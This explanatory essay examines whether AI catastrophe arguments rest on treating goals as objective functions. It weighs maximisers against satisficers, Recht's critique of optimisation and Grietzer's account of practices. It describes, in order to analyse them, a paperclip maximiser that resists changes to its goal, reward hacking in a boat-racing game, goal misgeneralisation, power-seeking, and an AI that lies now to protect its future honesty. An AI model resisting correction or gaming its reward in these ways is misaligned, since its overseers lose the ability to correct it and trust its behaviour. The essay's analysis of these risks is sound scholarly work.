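# Do AI catastrophe scenarios depend on treating goals as objective functions?

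## What optimisation means, and how it enters the argument about AI catastrophe

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest, or lowest, on some measure. Engineers use it to lay out computer chips and plan budgets. Developers use it to train modern artificial intelligence (AI) models, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it scores well on a chosen task. In many arguments that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, the AI is itself an optimiser, which pushes one quantity as high as it will go and sacrifices whatever that quantity leaves out. Critics reply that this view comes from a habit of treating minds and societies as optimisation problems, and that much of the danger disappears without that habit. Defenders answer that any sufficiently capable system with goals will tend towards unchecked optimisation, whatever people assumed at the start.

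### Ten hours and two goods

Suppose a clinic manager has ten hours of staff time to divide between seeing patients (x hours) and making follow-up calls (y hours). Only the hours spent seeing patients appear in the monthly figures. The true value of a plan is √x + √y, so both activities matter, and each further hour on either one adds less than the hour before.

An *objective function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a single number, which an optimiser tries to make as large (or as small) as possible. The manager's figures amount to an objective function that counts only x. The limit x + y = 10 is a *constraint*, a condition that a plan must meet to be available. A *maximiser* always picks the option with the highest expected score, however small the gain and whatever harm the score leaves out. A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a set standard.

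| Rule for choosing | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Satisficer that stops at x = 6 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Satisficer that stops at x = 9 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Maximiser of x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The even split is the best plan. As x increases beyond that, most of the damage comes at the very end. Moving from 5 hours to 6 lowers true value by about 0.02, while moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 0.84. The satisficer that stops at 6 does nearly as well as possible without any information about y, partly because its standard is sensible and partly because it stops there. A plan with x = 10 also meets the standard "at least 6", so a satisficer that happened to choose it would do as badly as the maximiser.

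*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of this result. In its model, people care about many features of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as an omitted feature is above that level, the robot can trade some of it for more of a feature its objective includes.

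How bad that is depends on how low the floor is. Follow-up calls cannot fall below zero hours, so the clinic ends up with a poor plan but not a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the loss has no limit, roughly, when no feature can rise or fall forever while overall value stays above a fixed level, and when the floor under an unmentioned feature is low enough. They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers score advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls, so early results would have reassured the designers.

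Adding the missing good to the objective does not always help. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent that has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. For some trade-offs between the two, the highest-scoring plan still gives up satisfaction completely. In the clinic example, if a plan's score is 2x + y, the maximiser again chooses ten hours of x and none of y, which scores 20, compared with 15 for the even split.

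The definition of a maximiser uses an *expected* score because most real choices have uncertain results. A *utility function* is an objective function that represents an agent's own preferences. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a maximiser might have to choose between four units of some good for certain and a coin flip that yields nine units or nothing. If utility equals the number of units, the certain option has an expected utility of 4 and the gamble 4.5, so the maximiser gambles. If utility is instead the square root of the number of units, the values are 2 and 1.5, so it takes the four units.

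Both agents maximise, and one of them is cautious, so "maximiser" describes only how an agent chooses. Whether a maximiser always wants more of something depends on its utility function, which may flatten out or stop rising altogether.

### The paperclip story

The best-known maximiser in this debate makes paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity, mentioned such a machine on a mailing list in March 2003. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom from the same year, describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does not hate people, but they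 depend on resources that it can use for something else. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips.

Many readers take the story as a warning about an AI that obeys a request for paperclips too literally. Bostrom's paper includes a version in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, but earlier it uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a very intelligent system could have. According to the entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different version, in which the builders aim for one goal but the process that produces the AI leaves it with another that is worthless by human standards.

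The difference matters for a common objection. In a LessWrong discussion, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, one participant remarks that nobody will build a paperclip maximiser. That is a fair reply to the story about obedience, but it does not answer the story about a worthless goal, in which nobody asked for paperclips.

Both failures have occurred on a small scale in real systems, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe an example of each in their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, published in *Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, developers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but chose the wrong reward, points, and the system steered in circles collecting them without finishing the race. In the second, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. The reward was reasonable, but the system learned to pick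 up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places where there were no monsters.

### From a bad score to a catastrophe

A boat going in circles harms nobody, so the argument needs a further step to get from a bad score to the end of humanity. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, supply it in mathematical form. Their agent knows how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest value of

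Σ P(outcome | plan) × score(outcome),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the score is a stand-in for what the designer wants. The score depends only on the outcome and ignores how the agent reached it, which is what they mean by a "consequentialist" objective.

They then compare two robots. One acts on the output of an untrained network and falls over. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen score as fully as it can, rearranging the world into states unlike anything people know or could live with. The first robot is useless but safe, and the second is dangerous only because it is competent. Under the paper's conditions, a designer could make a fixed objective of this kind safe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about human preferences.

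Marklund and colleagues grant that most known cases of reward hacking (scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture) are benign. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as stopping at x = 6 does for the clinic. Their theorem is a strong argument against the idea that a slightly wrong objective must have only slightly bad effects. But the theorem assumes an agent that picks the top-scoring plan, so it cannot show that the methods companies use will produce such an agent.

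### Training, behaviour and society

The argument about AI catastrophe is hard to discuss because "optimisation" is used for three different things. It can describe how developers train a model, how the finished model behaves, or how a whole society runs.

Training is optimisation because an algorithm searches through possible settings of the model for ones that score better. The resulting model need not search for anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which a designer optimised to keep water in the bottle but which optimises nothing itself. Any object could be said to "maximise" behaving as it does, so describing the cap this way does not show that it is an optimiser.

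Where a model does pursue an objective of its own, that objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may head for the red objects. Evolution is a looser analogy, as they acknowledge. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but some humans decide not to have children.

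The same gap appears in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner considers a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to do so. That processing was probably about rubbish, so there is no particular reason for the robot to start seeking button presses. Turner accepts that some systems could come to seek reward, but he doesn't expect it by default.

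None of this makes a trained model safe. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the belief that training yields a model which fully meets its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue that it practically never holds, because models have limited size, training data are finite and the search is imperfect. Yet they expect loss of control if developers keep optimising without a limit, because the result will differ from what anyone intended. A model whose behaviour departs from its training objective may maximise nothing, or it may pursue something nobody chose.

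For the same reason, it helps to say what is applying *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly a search favours higher scores. Training applies it to an AI, which may give the AI strange habits or goals. An AI that searches for effective plans applies it to the world, and in the catastrophe scenarios this second pressure turns the planet into factories.

Researchers disagree about what counts as optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and ranks them by an objective it explicitly represents. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, would also apply the word to controllers, which steer towards a result, as a thermostat does, but need not explicitly represent that result.

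Whether a society optimises anything tells us little about whether the people or AI models in it do. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, the political scientist Henry Farrell's review of a book by the computer scientist Ben Recht, describes a town that can pay for either a playground or a fire station. If residents disagree about how to weigh the two, a computer has no agreed objective to work on. That may be a good reason not to run a town by algorithm, but an AI model in that town could still have a definite objective. Conversely, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, treats bankruptcy as a slow selection process acting on firms. Even if that describes a market well, the managers inside a surviving firm need not be maximising anything.

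### Two questions about the framing

The *optimisation framing* is the habit of describing an agent, a society or a moral question as the search for the highest value of an objective function. Asking whether this framing drives the catastrophe scenarios raises a historical question, whether it led people to believe in the danger, and a logical one, whether the argument for the danger fails without it.

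Critics can point to a good deal of history. The LessWrong post *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* traces many very high estimates of doom to a period when people could hardly imagine general intelligence except as a utility maximiser. Its main example is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which pictures a programmer giving an AI a formal criterion of success and the AI searching until something satisfies it. Programmers now describe what they want in ordinary language, and models usually interpret them correctly. An older post, *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, contrasts AlphaGo, whose makers built it solely to play Go well, with the language model GPT-3, which learned to predict text. The post expresses doubt, with admitted low confidence, that anyone could simply insert a final goal into a system like GPT-3.

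In 2003, Bostrom wrote that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might have no top goal. He still recommended that designers give a superintelligence one, because a system with a clear and friendly top goal would have reason to keep it. At that point the single goal was partly a proposal for making AI safe, not just a result of people confusing a mathematical model with reality.

A belief can have a poor origin and still be true, so the history of the argument cannot show whether it is sound. But someone whose estimate of the danger rested on one model of how AI would work should lower that estimate when the model loses support, unless other evidence has replaced it. The post on utility-centric thinking reaches roughly this conclusion, and acknowledges that present systems might hold hidden goals or that people might lose control of AI in some other way.

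The logical question has no single answer, because different arguments need different premises. The argument that Bales and colleagues examine at most length holds that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any final goal. It assumes that the systems have goals, and Bales and colleagues think this assumption deserves more scrutiny than it has had. Having a goal does not require maximising, as the satisficer at x = 6 shows. Other routes to disaster do not require the AI to have a goal at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment alongside the case of an AI with the wrong objective, and points out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

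Nobody in this debate disputes the arithmetic of the ten hours. People disagree about how far it describes the machines that companies will build, and they part ways on five points:

- whether being rational commits an agent to maximising a utility function, or whether a sensible agent can go by rules, standards and good-enough results;
- whether having a goal, almost any goal, gives a capable system reason to gather power without limit;
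- whether the systems that companies train behave like maximisers, and whether further training makes them more so;
- whether developers can build a capable AI that stops at 6, and that still stops there after it has learned more or built a successor;
- how much danger remains from misuse, accident and competition if no system anywhere maximises anything.

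## The case that societies are not optimisation problems

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who researches machine learning and optimisation, makes the fullest recent case against the optimisation framing in his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026). As Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* stresses, Recht accepts that "mathematical rationality", or making decisions by calculation, does some jobs superbly. He objects to using it for every job, and above all to the hope that people could "compute our way to utopia".

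### From cheap diets to computer chips

Much of the book is history. In the 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig, who worked on military planning, found that planners had no reliable way to work out which actions would achieve a stated goal. According to The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, he wrote the problem as a mathematical model with one precise goal, its objective function, and solved it by a procedure now known as the simplex method.

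An early test was the cheapest adequate diet. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the yearly amounts of each food, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their prices, the task is to make

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

as small as possible while each nutrient stays at or above a required level. Everything here is linear, so doubling the amount of a food doubles both its cost and its nutrients, and that makes the best answer findable. The programmer and writer Jeremy Kun (2026), in a review of the book, recounts that a team of human "computers" spent 120 person-days solving a problem of this kind by hand. That figure helped Dantzig argue for money to build digital machines.

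The cheapest diet cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. "You wouldn't call that a diet," Recht said in the BCG Henderson Institute interview *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. Nobody had put taste or variety into the model, so both were lost, like the clinic's follow-up calls. A modeller can add rules about taste and variety, but Recht argues that such a list is very hard to finish. The method spread anyway. Dantzig recalled that turning a military problem into an economic one took little more than renaming the rows and columns.

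Chip design is the book's great success story. Engineers must arrange so many components that they can't try every layout. They simplified the task by building chips from ready-made blocks called "standard cells", then searched for good layouts with simulated annealing. The search starts from some layout and proposes a small random change. It keeps any change that lowers the quantity being minimised, such as the total length of wire. If a change raises that quantity by Δ, the search keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. The search can therefore escape a mediocre layout early on and settle into a good one later. Faster chips could then run heavier optimisation, which helped engineers design still faster chips.

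Recht thinks each of these tools has a "sweet spot". Statistics is most useful between two extremes, since it adds little when a treatment always works and can do little when results vary wildly. Machine learning suits problems that are too messy for a formula but regular enough to predict. Farrell's review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, concludes from this that usually the only way to find out whether machine learning can solve a problem is to solve it that way.

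Chip design suits optimisation because designers seal the chip off and control everything inside it. Nobody can do that to a society, whose members notice the plan, argue about it and change what they do. In Kun's summary of the book's test, the measure of success must be unambiguous and stay the same over time, the people affected must agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, and someone must be able to state the problem as an optimisation. Most political questions fail the first or second condition.

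Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who coined the word "satisficing", had reached a similar view in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. In a passage that Farrell quotes, Simon advises designers of cities, buildings and economies to stop trying to "optimize some hypothesized utility function" and instead to set satisfactory limits and welcome variety within them. Besides the difficulty of the calculation, his reason is that residents who help to plan their city are doing something worthwhile, which a score for the finished city leaves out. An optimiser could award points for participation, but a consultation that officials staged to earn those points would hardly be the kind of participation Simon valued.

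Kun agrees with much of Recht's case but thinks computers are marginal to it. The policies Recht attacks, such as rigid medical guidelines and government "nudges", mostly needed only pencil and paper. Kun also doubts that a clear measure is enough to put a problem in the sweet spot. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, have well-defined measures of success such as speed and memory use, but their makers still rely largely on rules of thumb because a full search would take too long.

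The line between chips and societies can also move. A society is hard to optimise as it stands, but whoever has enough power over it can make it simpler and easier to optimise. Recht observes that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, yet engineers have kept extending self-driving cars to new conditions. Farrell notes that they could deal with many of the remaining hard cases by clearing human drivers and cyclists off the road. Something similar has already happened in poker, where professionals began memorising tables produced by poker-solving software. The messiness of human life may therefore not protect people from a powerful AI.

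### How the tools hide their limits

Farrell considers the book's argument about how people judge AI one of its major contributions. Researchers commonly give every team the same data and task and rank the results by score. Such contests need clear outcomes and good data, which are also the conditions in which automated methods do best. Farrell adds that this makes the limits hard for enthusiasts to see, because they repeatedly watch machines win while the tasks that suit machines badly are never scored.

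*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) works out a mathematical version of the argument. It starts from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of expert judgement with simple statistical rules for predicting how people would behave. In one of the earliest cases, a parole study from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner a point for each of 21 favourable factors. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A 2000 review of 136 comparisons also favoured mechanical methods over experts. The mechanical methods were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of the comparisons, roughly level in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

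Recht argues that the rules of the comparison nearly guarantee this result. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will offend again. A forecaster who sees only the record must give all 100 the same probability p. Under a common measure, the Brier score, the penalty for each prisoner is (p − y)², where y is 1 if he offends and 0 if he does not. The average penalty is then

0.3(p − 1)² + 0.7p² = p² − 0.6p + 0.3,

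which is smallest at p = 0.3, the group's actual rate. Any other answer does worse, however wise the person who gives it. Other scoring rules may have a different best answer, but it will still depend only on the rate in the group. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": once people fix the measure, they have also fixed the best procedure. In practice, of course, a statistician must estimate the rate from past cases, and the estimate goes stale as the population changes.

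Experts reply that they notice things the table leaves out. Meehl himself gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. He granted that a clinician might notice the broken leg and make the better prediction, but he insisted on counting how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted an exception. That demand is hard to object to. Recht answers that the count still concerns averages, whereas a patient or a prisoner cares about one case. A doctor or a judge may also be weighing benefits that the score leaves out.

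The derivation shows that machines' long record of success under agreed measures is weak evidence about decisions that have no agreed measure. It does not show that people do better at those decisions, since without a measure there is no record of human success either. It also does not set a fixed limit on what machines can do. Recht notes that the range of machine-readable material is growing daily and that language models can now process detailed health records.

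### Trade-offs and disagreement

In a short argument about politics that Farrell quotes, Recht says that once people disagree about what to count as a cost, there is a trade-off, and "we can't optimize a trade-off." We can test this with Farrell's example of a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station. Suppose the playground scores 10 for parents and 0 for shopkeepers, the fire station scores 0 for parents and 10 for shopkeepers, and a modest version of both scores 4 for each group.

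The usual way to merge two scores a and b is a weighted sum, wa + (1 − w)b, with w between 0 and 1. The playground gets 10w, the fire station gets 10(1 − w) and the compromise gets 4 whatever the weight. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, the playground or the fire station always gets at least 5. The compromise therefore never wins, even though no other option is better for both groups.

| Option | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Lower of the two scores | √a + √b |
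|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (10, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Fire station (0, 10) | 5 | 7 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Compromise (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This is a fair warning about a common practice. *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* explains that machine-learning researchers often combine their objectives into a weighted sum because efficient methods exist for handling a single number. But the example is a problem only for weighted sums, as the last two columns show. An objective function that scores each option by the lower of its two numbers selects the compromise, and so does the objective function that gave true value in the clinic.

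The choice between these formulas depends on the town's situation. If the town faces the same decision every year, it can alternate between the extremes and give each group an average of 5, so the compromise is worse. If it will build only once, tossing a coin also gives each group an expected 5, but one group will get nothing. A planner who maximises the expected value of the lower score would rate the coin toss at 0 and choose the compromise.

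Any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list of options fits some objective function, because one can number the options from worst to best. This may be why so many people see no difference between weighing values and optimising them. In The Kramer Is Now's *Trade-Offs Versus Optimization* (2020), an ethicist who sees a large difference expects readers to ask immediately what it is. On the mathematics alone, that question is reasonable, so the critics need cases where no complete ranking exists.

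One source of such cases is *incommensurability*, the lack of any common scale for two goods. A resident might think neither the playground nor the fire station is better. If she thought them exactly equal, adding a bench to the playground would make her prefer it. But she might still find neither better, even though she is sure the bench improves the playground. No set of numbers fits these judgements, because the fire station would have to equal the playground both with and without the bench, and those have different values. A defender of objective functions can reply that she hasn't finished thinking. That will be true of some residents, but it doesn't seem true of everyone who hesitates between children's play and safety from fire.

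Political disagreement causes trouble even when every resident has a complete ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that majority votes can run in a circle. Add a tax cut to the town's choices, and suppose three blocs of equal size rank them like this:

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Playground | Fire station | Tax cut |
| Shopkeepers | Fire station | Tax cut | Playground |
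| Pensioners | Tax cut | Playground | Fire station |

Two of the three blocs prefer the playground to the fire station, two prefer the fire station to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the playground. No set of scores can match these majority preferences, because each option would have to score higher than the next all the way round the circle. The town can adopt another rule to break the circle, but that rule then determines which option wins, and residents can disagree about the rule. Dan Davies makes a similar point about measures in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, his review of Recht in Back of Mind. Once people have chosen a measure, any departure from the optimiser's answer is worse by definition, so the choice of measure largely determines the result and is a convenient place to bias it.

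Decisions that look purely technical can involve the same disagreement. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) gives the example of public contracts, which an algorithm might seem well suited to award on cost and quality. But an algorithm may be unable to tell a corrupt official who steers a contract to a relative from one who steers it to a newly arrived community and may be bringing that community into political life.

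This is a good case against using any single score to make a town's decisions. But an AI with its own scoring rule would not need the residents' agreement, and if Recht and Simon are right, its score would leave out much of what the residents care about. The critics' argument makes catastrophe less likely only if it also gives a reason to think that nobody will build a powerful system of that kind, or that human affairs are too unruly for one to steer. That unruliness gives some reason to doubt that detailed central planning would work, but less reason to doubt that a system could simply take resources, since conquerors have done so without an optimal plan for the societies they overran.

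### Chiang, Alexander and the origin of the fear

Some critics go further and argue that the fear of AI grew out of the habits of the people who hold it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the best-known version of this argument in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries, improves itself, and eventually covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology executives find this believable because they run their companies the same way, pursuing growth regardless of the harm to others. He writes that they cannot easily imagine the end of capitalism, so they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

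The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts the likeness and extends it to evolution, markets and electoral politics, which all push hard towards one result and neglect the rest of what people value. A superintelligent AI might therefore well resemble a corporation. But he rejects the inference that something is imaginary because it resembles something familiar. By the same reasoning, the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars would prove that nobody can ever build a fusion power plant. As a psychiatrist, he also distrusts talk of projection. He describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is the one who hates them, and are then astonished to learn that the husband is abusive.

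Alexander also disputes the history, pointing out that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. This weakens Chiang's story about executives but leaves room for a different one. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, traces the idea to groups on the fringes of the technology world in the early 2000s, whose members wanted to apply "hyper-rational thinking" to themselves and to the world. His account fits the dates better. It is also consistent with Goree (2021), who finds in *Tracing the Origins of Optimizationism* that computer scientists treat optimisation almost as an ideology and assume, for instance, that their students are trying to minimise the work they do. Davies has a kinder explanation, that belief in runaway machine intelligence is an understandable extrapolation from a real loop between better chips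 and better optimisation.

A small calculation shows how much an origin story can prove. Suppose a reader has looked at the arguments and puts the chance of serious danger at 20%. She then hears executives sound the alarm. If they would do so with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it is not, her estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Now suppose Chiang persuades her that they would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 in either case, because doing so reflects how they do business. The alarm is then no evidence either way, and she goes back to the 20% she had reached from the arguments. Even if Chiang's psychological explanation is completely right, it cannot take her below that figure.

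A belief's origin can count more heavily against it if that origin also shaped the arguments for it, as it did for anyone whose estimate rested on picturing AI as a utility maximiser. So the history is useful mainly for showing which premises to check. Newport and Goree, who point to a habit of thought, help more with this than Chiang, who points to a motive.

Chiang's essay does make claims about AI itself. In a closing passage reproduced in MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang suggests that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. Alexander's account of Facebook is a good answer. Facebook's employees know that users value friendships away from the screen, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. Knowing what people want doesn't entail caring about it, in a company and perhaps in a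 machine. Chiang also suggests that superintelligence is such a vague notion that it could take almost any form, including a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. A commenter on Slate Star Codex replied that if every form is equally likely, there is no reason to expect most of them to be safe to live with.

Another commenter there thought Alexander had misread the essay, and that it was about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only as a way to discuss them. Chiang's later remarks give this some support. He said in an interview, reported in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. On that reading, the essay does not weaken the argument for AI catastrophe, and the likeness between companies and machines is a reason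 to worry about both, particularly when competing companies build the machines.

### What Recht says about AI catastrophe

Recht comments only briefly on the catastrophe scenarios, though his book could easily be read as a rebuttal of them. His sharpest comments are in an August 2025 blog post, which Mason (2025) quotes at length in a piece of the same title, *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*. Recht mocks AI developers for talking about paperclip maximisation and for pondering "implausible hypotheticals" in which a robot sent to fetch coffee kills the family pet. He writes that while they worried about such things, they ignored decades of warnings about what happens when people converse with machine-made text. He points to news reports of a suicide and a psychotic episode among chatbot users, and to a randomised trial that he reads as evidence that chatbots make people miserable.

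In *The Bookmaker* (The Point, 2024), Recht and Leif Weatherby also reviewed a book by the election forecaster Nate Silver. They say Silver wants readers to respect a scientific consensus that language models will become sentient and kill everyone, and they reply that no such consensus exists.

Recht is scornful of the scenarios and thinks they have drawn attention away from people whom chatbots are harming now. He does not argue in either piece that a maximiser would be harmless or that the danger disappears once people stop thinking in terms of objective functions. He does not argue either point in his paper on Meehl, which is about parole boards and clinics. The catastrophe argument could still be sound even if he is right about the neglect, because a developer who overlooks a present harm can still be correct about a future one.

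Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) challenge the scenarios more directly in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents, and compare them with earlier technologies that changed how societies handle information. If a model is more like a library or a market than a person with plans, there is no agent to pursue paperclips or strawberries. This claim is about the models companies have built, and the untidiness of towns isn't evidence for or against it.

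## The case that rational agents do not pursue goals as quantities

A town may lack an agreed score only because its residents disagree, and each resident could still have a private one. The writer Peli Grietzer denies that sensible individuals run their lives by such a score. He argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) that "rational people don't have goals" and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as making paperclips. Grietzer thinks it is a mistake to assume that a mature intelligence would organise itself around a final goal at all.

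### Mathematics as the model case

Grietzer begins with a puzzle about good lives. Friends who talk frankly have reasons for doing so, but it is hard to say what they are aiming at. If the talk matters only as an exercise of reason, it becomes a kind of ritual, whereas real friends hope it will bring them closer. But the good of friendship is hard to find if such talks matter only for their results, because they are much of what friendship is.

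His solution is that the friends are taking part in a *practice*, an activity with its own standards of excellence, such as mathematics or friendship, in which good work tends to make more good work possible. He borrows the word from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice includes actions, habits, standards for judging the actions, and resources. In mathematics these might be proofs, a mathematician's ways of working, a shared sense of which results matter, and tools from earlier results. An act in a practice is roughly like a note in a melody, which isn't there just to get to the end of the tune and would mean little by itself.

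Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao gives an open-ended list of 21 qualities that can make mathematics good, including rigour, elegance, usefulness and clear teaching. He sees no obvious way to rank all work on one scale, and he thinks a field can suffer if mathematicians pursue one or two qualities at the expense of the rest. He imagines one field full of astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving, and another in which mathematicians keep finding shorter proofs of classical results but discover nothing new. Both fields seem active for a while but then struggle to attract young mathematicians.

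Tao also observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Endre Szemerédi's proof was very hard to follow, but it introduced a way of approximating enormous networks by simpler ones, which other researchers later used in several fields. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof, and its method led to further theorems. Tao tentatively suggests that a single notion of quality may lie behind the whole list.

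A maximiser could accept all of this by counting elegant proofs and strong theorems, and treating a feel for the larger story as a way to get more of them. Similarly, if people found that freedom reliably brings comfort, health and long life, someone looking for final goals would conclude that freedom was only a means to those things. Grietzer would instead take this as evidence that freedom is a real excellence, because good things that support one another form a healthy whole. He points out that people defend quantum physics by mentioning the technology it made possible, without meaning that the technology is the only reason to value the physics.

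That fairly describes how people argue about value, but it doesn't show that they are right to argue that way. Tao's article fits both readings, because he discusses how a field should divide scarce money and attention, and a maximiser would ask that too.

### Why good work has to lead to more of it

Grietzer describes the attitude of someone devoted to a practice as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing mathematics well, and a kind person promotes kindness by kind means. He thinks this attitude makes sense only if the practice meets a "material efficacy condition". Mathematics meets it if the acts that are best as mathematics are also roughly the mathematical acts that do most to bring about good mathematics in future.

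The match between doing good mathematics and advancing mathematics is only rough, and it holds only in ordinary circumstances. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who promises $100 billion for research if the leading mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The division would be poor mathematics, but it would advance the subject more than a fine theorem would.

He also gives an example about careers. Someone who dreams of great acting could first become President of the United States, since directors would then be eager to work with her. Or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and meet better and better directors, who would improve her acting further. The second route gives her skills and a reputation that are useful for acting but little else. If most worthwhile activities work like this, an agent devoted to one of them loses little by not seeking power in general.

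Gambling, for instance, fails the condition because it tends to use up the money that further gambling needs. But some terrible activities meet it, as when conquest supplies the soldiers and taxes for more conquest. Grietzer grants that "anti-excellence" can promote itself too, and he offers the condition as necessary, not sufficient. It may help explain why a good practice lasts, but it isn't enough to show that a practice is good. A reader replying to the essay in The Gradient raised a related worry that if a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which rules out nothing.

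### A mismatch between human values and maximisers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, are known for their pessimism about giving any AI human values. Grietzer thinks they have noticed a real difficulty but partly misread it. In his view, human values look fragile and arbitrary when people try to turn them into a quantity to maximise, because they hold those values as participants in practices.

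A planner that judged Aristotle's work to be the best philosophy ever written would have to decide whether to fill the universe with separate copies of ancient Greece, each producing its own Aristotle, and whether the second copy would be worth as much as the first. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher who is trying to do good philosophy never has to answer them, because she needs to judge only where her own work might take the subject.

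Science is a more practical example. Scientists who wanted above all to maximise the spread of what each saw as the truth would have reason to use propaganda, bribery and fraud. Science goes better when scientists try to influence its future mainly by doing good research. Their colleagues can then take up the best work and drop much of the rest, so no single scientist's plan decides where the field goes.

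A clever maximiser might adopt the same restraint, reasoning that honest science yields more truth in the long run. Grietzer replies that a quantity such as "overall excellence in science" loses its meaning outside the practice, but he concedes that this might not deter a planner able to simulate whole civilisations. He therefore agrees with the pessimists that a powerful maximiser would be nearly impossible to align with human values. He also accepts that maximisers may be a natural kind of agent, but denies that they are the only one. This is reassuring only if developers can build the other kind.

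### Two scores with limits

The mismatch also affects traits that developers would want in an AI, such as honesty and willingness to accept correction. An AI that maximised its lifetime honesty might lie now to stop people from making it less honest later. An absolute ban on lying avoids that problem, but Grietzer suspects, as many do, that an advanced AI would find a way around it. He would rather have an AI that promotes honesty honestly. He calls honesty and kindness "adverbial practices" because they concern how one does everything else.

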